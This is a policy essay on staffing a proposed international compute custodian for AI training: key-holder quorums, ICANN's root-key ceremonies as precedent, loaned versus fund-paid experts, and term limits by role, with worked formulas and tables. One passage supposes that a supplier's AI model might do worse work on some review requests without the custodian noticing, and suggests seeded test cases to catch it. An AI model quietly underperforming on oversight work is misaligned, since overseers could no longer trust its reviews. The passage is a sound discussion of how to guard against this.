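The number of applicants suggests that many experts will work for an international body without pay if they don't have to move or resign, but not that they could staff a custodian. If each of the panel's 40 members gave one day a week, they would provide as much labour as eight full-time staff. At that rate, a custodian would need 350 volunteers to replace 70 full-time evaluators. The panel could also withstand American opposition because it can publish a report without the US government's consent, whereas a custodian could hardly control American chips without it.

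Advising suits part-time work because other people can check the advice before anyone acts on it. If a panel member with a stake in an AI company plays down a risk, the other 39 can object, and readers can compare the report with the evidence. The panel can also postpone a chapter for a month with little harm. A key-holder's signature, however, takes effect at once, and a company may need another the next day.

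The six-day training run in the earlier example needed five approvals, each signed by five of nine key-holders. If absences were independent and each key-holder were available on 90% of days, all five approvals would go through on time in more than 99% of cases. If the key-holders had other jobs and were each available on only 60% of days, the share would fall to 21%. The custodian could appoint more key-holders, but each would be another person an intelligence service could approach.

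ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's domain names, relies on trusted volunteers from several countries to help protect the key that secures the top of the address system. It holds four signing ceremonies a year, and at least three of a group of seven volunteers normally have to attend each one. When the pandemic stopped travel in 2020, volunteers sent ICANN's staff the keys to their deposit boxes, and the staff prepared nine months of signatures at one ceremony.

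Part-time custody works for ICANN because its schedule is predictable and it can sign far ahead. A compute custodian couldn't sign licences far ahead, because each chip has to generate a new random number before it receives one. If key-holders handed their credentials to the staff in an emergency, they would give up the protection that the quorum is supposed to provide. Part-time key-holders might still be practical if licences lasted for months, but then the custodian would take months to stop a run it no longer trusted.

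### AI systems as a substitute for staff

AI systems could reduce the number of experts a custodian needs to hire or borrow. They can already do some security work that used to be too expensive to attempt, such as formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Human experts needed 20 person-years to do this for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that AI models were making such proofs feasible for far more software.

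A custodian could use the same method on the software in its signing machines. It wouldn't have to trust the company that supplied the model, because a separate and much simpler program checks every step of the proof and would reject any proof with an error, accidental or deliberate.

People would still have to decide what to prove. A proof might show that the signing software can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That would be a valuable guarantee, but it wouldn't cover larger inputs, or an attacker who opens the machine or bribes an engineer. A custodian would need at least a few specialists who could see what a proof had left out.

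Most of an evaluator's work has no such checker. No program can prove that a company described its training run honestly or that its explanation for a gap in the monitoring data is true. AI models could save evaluators a lot of time, for example by reading a million lines of code and marking the suspicious parts, but an evaluator would still have to judge the result.

The more serious difficulty is that the best models come from the companies the custodian would oversee. A company that ran the model on its own servers might see a competitor's confidential request. It could also change the model or withdraw it during a dispute. Even without intending harm, the company might train a model that does worse work on some kinds of request, and the custodian's evaluators would see only a review that had found nothing wrong.

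The custodian could run models on its own cluster, which would protect confidential requests and prevent a supplier from changing the model unnoticed. It could use open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the best of these are Chinese and some months behind the leading models, so one state's companies would again supply much of the custodian's expertise. Having two companies' models review each request would help if they made different mistakes. If each missed 20% of dishonest requests independently, only 4% would get past both, but models trained on similar data are likely to miss many of the same ones.

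Regular tests would therefore matter more than the choice of supplier. The custodian could mix requests containing known false statements in with ordinary requests and count how many each model caught. Its own experts would have to invent these test cases and keep them secret, so even a heavily automated custodian would need some evaluators as skilled as the people who write the companies' requests.

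### From the salary to the lender

A loan solves the pay problem in the narrow sense. In the earlier example, a researcher took home about $437,000 a year from an AI company, compared with $147,000 for a P-4 in Vienna. If the company or a government kept paying the full amount, the custodian would get the researcher's skills without paying a salary.

But the lender would then control the expert's income and next job. Governments also fund regular staff, but they do so jointly through a common budget, and no single government can stop the pay of an official whose decision it dislikes. A lender can respond to such a decision by declining to extend the loan. Borrowing from a company would be worse, because an evaluator who kept the company's shares would lose money by refusing its request and might gain by refusing a competitor's.

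The custodian as a whole would also come to depend on its lenders. Suppose one government lent 20 of the custodian's 70 evaluators and recalled them after a decision it opposed. The custodian would lose 29% of its evaluators, and if successors took nine months to recruit and eighteen to train, it would need more than two years to recover. The government might never have to carry out the threat, since managers would know that a refusal could leave them short of evaluators for that long.

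A better arrangement, which Pakistan proposed in the 1997 debate, is for governments to pay into trust funds and let the UN recruit in its usual way. A custodian could use such a fund to hire experts it chose itself, under its own rules, so a donor couldn't recall anyone. Raising the pay of 20 evaluators from the Vienna level to the company level would cost about $5.8 million a year. If no donor could provide more than a tenth of that, losing one would put at risk the extra pay of at most two evaluators, rather than the service of all 20. Donors could also pay for five years in advance, which would cost about $29 million.

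Governments may still prefer loans, both for the influence and because a lender can pay an expert the market rate from its own budget without the secretariat having to defend the salary. With a fund, the member states would have to agree openly that some of the custodian's evaluators should earn more than its head.

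## Setting terms of service for each role in a compute custodian

A custodian has to decide how long each expert may stay, whether it hires them or borrows them. The limit should differ by role because a key-holder and an evaluator do very different jobs, even though a single limit would be easy to administer. A good term depends on how long a newcomer needs to become capable, how fast their knowledge goes out of date, how soon improper ties form, and how much harm one compromised person could do.

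### What decides a good term

New IAEA safeguards inspectors begin with six months of structured training, according to the agency's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), and the GAO earlier estimated that they needed one to two years to become fully capable. A custodian's key-holder, who checks requests against a written procedure, might need only a few months. An engineer who maintains the signing machines might need two or three years, because no other employer would have the same ones.

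Evaluators' knowledge probably goes out of date fastest. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes in half of attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models could handle some tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, the length will grow about 32-fold in the eighteen months an evaluator might take to learn the job.

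This trend describes AI models, so it is only indirect evidence about evaluators. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) mentions more direct evidence from another METR study, which suggests that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. At that pace, two years away from the company would leave an evaluator as far behind as four years used to.

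Judgment seems to lose its value more slowly than coding skill as AI models improve. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a task close to what a custodian's evaluators would do. In a year the models went from clearly below METR's standard to borderline above it, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Within one term, models might therefore overtake an evaluator hired to read code, while an evaluator who is good at deciding what to test would stay valuable for longer.

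Skills in physical security and procedure go out of date the slowest. An inspector who knows how to examine a seal, record who handled a device and keep two people in the room will need to learn about new equipment, but the principles will be much the same in twenty years.

Nobody seems to have measured how soon improper ties form, so regulators set rotation limits by judgment. Every five years, two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, rotate the managers who supervise large banks, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. A third, the FDIC, had no such rule, and the GAO argued that adopting one could limit close relationships with bank management.

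The harm one person could do depends on how the custodian divides its powers. A single key-holder can't approve anything without a quorum, and a dishonest evaluator can help only one training run at a time. But an engineer who knows the signing machines could show an attacker how to bypass the quorum.

### When replacing someone is worth the disruption

Longer service always raises the share of time that a post has a capable occupant, so that measure alone can never justify a limit. A limit makes sense if officials become less useful the longer they stay. Suppose an official's usefulness falls at a yearly rate *k*, because knowledge goes out of date and the risk of capture grows. If everyone serves *T* years, needs *r* years to learn the job and leaves the post empty for *v* years, the average usefulness of the post is:

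(e^(−*kr*) − e^(−*kT*)) / (*k* × (*T* + *v*))

The best time to replace someone is when their usefulness has fallen to this average, which accounts for the vacancy and the successor's training. The table assumes eighteen months of learning and a six-month vacancy.

| Yearly decline in usefulness | 3-year term | 7-year term | 14-year term | 25-year term | Best term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 41% | 67% | 74% | 71% | 15 years |
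| 5% | 38% | 59% | 59% | 50% | 10 years |
| 20% | 27% | 33% | 23% | 14% | 5 years |

At a 5% decline, terms of seven and fourteen years give the same result, and the best term is only two points better. For many jobs, the exact length therefore has little effect on the quality of the work, and the custodian can choose it for other reasons, such as recruitment or security. At a 20% decline, which may be realistic for evaluators, a 25-year career gives less than half the value of a seven-year term.

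Training can reduce the need for turnover. If evaluators spent part of each year doing research on the custodian's cluster, and this cut the decline in their skills from 20% to 5%, their best term of service would increase from five years to ten.

The formula leaves out how much damage a captured official could do. A corrupt engineer might do most of that damage in a week, so shorter service gives weak protection in the most dangerous posts. Dividing the work so that nobody can act alone protects the custodian from the first day.

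### Four designs compared

A custodian could strictly limit how long everyone can serve, as the OSCE does with its ten-year limit. It could set a limit but let its head make exceptions, as the IAEA does. It could also offer long, non-renewable terms, or offer careers and regularly change what each person works on.

| Design | Official's own government | Foreign intelligence service | Companies under inspection | Entrenchment | Main cost |
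|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | Weak: many need a job at home | Mixed: agents leave, but more people know the system | Weak: many need a new employer | Strong | Lost expertise |
| Limit with exceptions | Weak: governments can also lobby for exceptions | Mixed | Weak for those who may have to leave | Weak if indispensable staff stay | Power for whoever grants exceptions |
| Long single term | Moderate: no renewal to seek | Mixed | Moderate: the next job matters mainly near the end | Moderate | Hard to correct a bad appointment |
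| Career with changes of duty | Fairly strong: no need to return home | Mixed: agents can stay for decades, but fewer people know the system | Fairly strong if assignments change often | Moderate | Outdated knowledge |

None of the designs offers much protection against a foreign intelligence service; vetting and divided access matter more for that. A career system can reduce entrenchment by requiring engineers to hand over their duties.

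The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows how hard it can be to enforce regular changes of duty. It has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978 and planned to move them at least every five years to keep them objective. A move cost an inspector $7,700 on average, and the GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation* found that the NRC had not yet required any moves because it feared resignations.

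By 1997, the NRC's five-year rule had taken effect, but more inspectors were leaving each year and qualified replacements were running short (NRC, 1997). The commissioners extended the limit to seven years in 1998 for budget reasons (NRC, 1998). They raised it to ten years in September 2025 because posts were still hard to fill (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*), a problem one commissioner had blamed on the forced moves (Hanson, 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). The regulator has therefore used three different limits for the same danger, and it based neither increase on how fast inspectors form ties.

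The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) sets rules meant to offset longer postings at the fuel plants in its highest security category. Inspectors must spend at least a week each year at another site, and they normally can't return to a plant where they have served. A promotion at the same plant doesn't restart the ten years. A new inspector typically overlaps with the old one for about three months.

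Such rules still need enough staff to carry them out. The NRC (2026) gave its 2025 measure of inspectors' "objectivity through diverse experience" a red rating, the worst of three. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated inconsistent guidance on tours and objectivity. The rating and the investigation show that the NRC had trouble applying its own safeguards, but they don't prove that inspectors had become too close to plant managers.

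If a custodian's inspectors lived near headquarters and travelled to data centres, they could rotate between companies without moving house, which is the most unpopular part of the American system.

### The power to grant exceptions

Zhang and Inomata heard about two equally competent IAEA specialists whose managers had recommended them for long-term appointments. The agency needed both, but its ceiling on such appointments left room for only one. The other had to leave, and nobody gave a convincing reason for the choice.

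This is unfair to the person who leaves, and it also affects everyone still waiting for a decision. Suppose a custodian has 70 evaluators, ten of them reach the limit each year, and its head is allowed to keep four of those ten. If people start worrying about the decision three years ahead, then at any given time 30 evaluators have a reason to please the head. One of them might soften a report on a company whose licence the head wants to approve, even if the head is honest and would never have punished a critical report.

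A government or company that wins over the head can also use this power to influence those 30 evaluators without approaching any of them. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can recall the Director-General at any time, so a Council member could pressure the Director-General, who could then pressure staff.

Zhang and Inomata recommended strict criteria and a documented decision for every case. Written reasons would make an unfair choice easier to challenge, but the same person would still choose. A custodian could remove most of that person's discretion by having an independent panel decide who qualifies, then drawing lots among those who do. It could also advertise each post as either career or fixed-term and never convert it. Staff would then have nothing to gain from pleasing the head as their limit approached.

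Either rule would sometimes make the custodian lose its best specialist. Such losses can matter: the OPCW needed to bring back people who knew the Syrian case. The custodian could allow a small emergency exception, such as a one-year extension that a body independent of the head must approve and publish.

### The internet's root-key ceremonies

The closest working example to a panel of key-holders is ICANN's Trusted Community Representatives, volunteers who help guard the top key of the internet's domain name system. Computers use that key to check that the address they receive for a website is genuine.

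Fourteen of these representatives are cryptographic officers, seven for each of two secure sites in the United States. Each officer has a physical key to a safe-deposit box at the site, and the boxes hold the smart cards that activate the signing machine. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, the officers also watch the ceremony and report to the wider internet community on whether ICANN conducted it properly. (IANA is the part of ICANN's work that includes managing the top of the domain name system.) Seven other representatives keep, at home or elsewhere, smart cards that could help recover a backup of the signing key after a disaster.

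Volunteers apply by sending a statement of interest, and ICANN chooses among them when a place opens up. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* asks for integrity, sound judgment and some understanding of the system, but strong technical knowledge is not the main test. Candidates must pass a background check and can't work for ICANN, its affiliate PTI or Verisign, the company that maintains the system's top-level records.

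ICANN wants the group to be geographically diverse but sets no quota. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists officers from 13 countries: five people from Europe, three from Africa, two each from Asia and South America, and one each from Australia and the United States. The 12 reserves are less diverse, with five Americans and three Dutch, so ICANN may find it harder to keep this balance as officers leave.

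ICANN's Trusted Community Representatives receive no salary. At first they paid their own travel costs, which was supposed to keep them independent of ICANN. In its *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014), ICANN asked whether covering expenses would weaken that independence. It now offers airfare, accommodation and a stipend, though representatives can still choose to pay their own way (IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*). Unpaid work is practical because a ceremony usually takes three to four hours and an officer attends one or two a year. A custodian's key-holders might have to sign every day, in which case they would need a salary.

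The original 2010 plan set no length of service. ICANN can now require officers to retire after five years, but it replaces at most one for this reason at each ceremony, starting with the longest-serving. An officer who resigns stays until a successor is ready. The seven people who guard the backup have no term limit.

In practice, officers have stayed much longer than five years. The 15 who have left served between 3 and 15 years, with a median of 12. Three of the present 14 have passed the five-year mark, including one who has served since 2010. ICANN appointed the original group all at once, so their replacements were clustered too. No officer left between 2016 and 2021, and then 11 of the 14 seats changed hands between 2022 and 2025. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025) records the replacement of two officers on the same day.

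By January 2014, ICANN had not removed any representative for lack of integrity. This is only weak evidence that long service would be safe at a custodian, because few people would gain much by bribing an ICANN representative. ICANN broadcasts the ceremonies, publishes the scripts and signs routine material, so outsiders could notice a false signature. By contrast, a custodian's key-holders would decide whether companies could use computing facilities worth billions of dollars, often on the basis of confidential requests.

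### The people who have left

One drawback of rotation is that it increases the number of former staff who know how the security works. Suppose *N* = 60 posts give access to details of the signing machines, alarms and inspections, each person serves *T* years, and departures are spread evenly over time. After *Y* years, *N* × *Y* / *T* people will have left.

| Length of service | In post | Left after 21 years | Total who know the system |
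|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| 14 years | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| 25 years | 60 | About 50 | About 110 |

An intelligence service would therefore have more than twice as many people to approach under the seven-year limit. If each current or former staff member who knows the system has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it each year, the custodian should expect about 3.2 leaks in 21 years with seven-year terms and 1.8 with 25-year careers. The gap is smaller than the table suggests because current staff can also leak, and many former staff left only a few years ago.

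When an official leaves, the custodian can solve part of this problem by cancelling their badge and passwords and replacing the key shares. But the official still remembers where the cameras are, which alarms the guards ignore and which colleague has money troubles. These steps also can't show whether the official secretly copied a document or a key share before leaving.

Some of this knowledge loses value when the custodian changes its equipment. If it completely redesigned its signing machines after fourteen years, by year 21 only former staff who had left in the past seven years would have worked with the new design. That would be 60 people under a seven-year limit and about 17 if staff had long careers. Locks built into chips are harder to change, because the old chips may stay in use for years.

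Cryptographers' more general answer is to design a system that stays secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the keys. Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed this principle for military ciphers in the 19th century. ICANN follows it and publishes its ceremony scripts, so a former officer has few secrets to sell. A custodian could also publish much of its signing procedure, but it would have to keep evaluators' test cases and its methods for catching disguised work secret.

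The internet's system also uses a top key, which is rarely needed, to authorize a working key that signs the everyday records. According to CircleID, the working key changes every 90 days, whereas the top key had changed only once before the replacement now under way. A custodian could use a similar arrangement, in which chips recognize the top key permanently but accept a working key only until the top key authorizes a newer one. Old shares of the working key would then become useless, even if a whole quorum of former key-holders had kept theirs. The chips would need a secure record of the latest working key, and the custodian would have to guard the top key even more strictly.

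### Terms for each role

The options below follow from rough estimates of learning time, ageing knowledge and possible harm. A custodian with better figures might reasonably choose differently.

| Role | Time to learn | Knowledge ages | Harm one person could do | Possible term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-holder | A few months | Slowly | Little without a quorum | Single nine-year term |
| Inspector | One to two years | Slowly | Usually one site at a time | Career with changing assignments |
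| Hardware-security engineer | Two to three years | Moderately | Could expose the whole system | Career with divided knowledge |
| Evaluator | About eighteen months | Fast | Usually one training run at a time | Single seven-year term for most, careers for a few |
| Manager | One to two years | Moderately | Could influence many decisions | Single five-year term in the post |

Key-holders learn quickly, so replacing them loses less expertise than replacing engineers. If learning the job takes six months, a vacancy lasts six months and a key-holder's usefulness declines by 2% a year, the formula gives a best term of about ten years. A nine-year term would let a panel of nine replace one member each year. Such a term suits people near retirement. A career appointment would suit younger key-holders better, but it would leave the same person in a politically sensitive post for decades.

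The main danger with inspectors is that they become too familiar with a particular company or site. Their skills age slowly, so making them leave the custodian would waste expertise. But there are only a few large AI companies to inspect, so a ban on returning to the same company would soon leave no inspectors available. It would be more practical to draw each team by lot and pair inspectors who have not recently worked together.

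The case for career appointments is strongest for hardware-security engineers. They take longest to train, and each one who leaves is another outsider who knows the system's weaknesses. The custodian would have to prevent entrenchment without term limits, for example through regular absences and a rule that each critical job must have two engineers who can do it. It should also ensure that no engineer knows all the defences. If member states insisted on turnover, fourteen-year terms would be much safer than seven-year ones.

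Terms for evaluators are the hardest to set. Their knowledge ages quickly, which favours short service, but they are most likely to leave for AI companies, which favours long service. A single seven-year term makes sense only if the custodian pays them during a waiting period before they can join an AI company. If it can't afford that, careers at the custodian with regular research time would probably be safer.

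A few career evaluators would be useful in either case, to keep the secret test cases and remember old decisions. If one career evaluator and one seven-year evaluator reviewed each request, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of them still worked there five years later, compared with 49% for two seven-year evaluators. The custodian should recruit separately for the two kinds of post, so that no evaluator has to please a manager to move from one to the other.

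Managers could be career specialists who run a department for five years and then return to technical work. They would have time to learn the job but not to build a personal power base, and they wouldn't need an outside employer when the term ended. But a good specialist may be a poor manager. Managers hired from outside would need longer to learn and, like evaluators, would face the problem of finding their next job.

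### Replacing nine key-holders

The custodian could give the first nine key-holders terms ranging from five to thirteen years, and every later key-holder nine years, so that all nine don't leave at once. The schedule below uses the three political groups suggested earlier for a quorum of six: the United States and its allies (A), China and its closest partners (B), and states outside both camps (C).

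| Seat | Group | First holder leaves at end of year | Second holder leaves at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | B | 6 | 15 |
| 3 | C | 7 | 16 |
| 4 | A | 8 | 17 |
| 5 | B | 9 | 18 |
| 6 | C | 10 | 19 |
| 7 | A | 11 | 20 |
| 8 | B | 12 | 21 |
| 9 | C | 13 | 22 |

From year 5, one key-holder leaves each year and eight experienced ones remain. Each group changes one member every three years, so no government has to replace all its preferred people at once while relations are bad. The custodian should draw lots for the first terms, because otherwise governments would compete for the thirteen-year seat.

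A successor could start six months early as a deputy without a working share. For the first three months, the deputy would watch the outgoing key-holder check requests. For the next three, the deputy would check the same requests independently and sign with a test key that no chip accepts. On the last day of the term, the nine people who will then hold the key would receive new shares, and witnesses would watch the custodian destroy the outgoing key-holder's signing device. This overlap would add about 6% to the panel's salary bill.

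If a key-holder resigned or died, the deputy for that seat would serve the rest of the term, so the other dates would stay the same. A late appointment is harder to deal with. ICANN's rule that officers stay until a successor is ready would keep all nine seats filled at a custodian, but it would also give a government that liked the present key-holder a reason to block a successor. Limiting such extensions to six months, after which the deputy would take over automatically, would remove that incentive.

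The deputy would need written instructions for rare events as well as ordinary days. A cryptographic officer writing for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, described the 57th root-key ceremony in 2025 as the first in the officer's two years in the role without a departure from the script. If a procedure that ICANN has repeated for fifteen years still needs improvisation, a custodian's first instructions will have gaps. Its key-holders should record each departure, explain why it was necessary and revise the instructions before the next person takes over.
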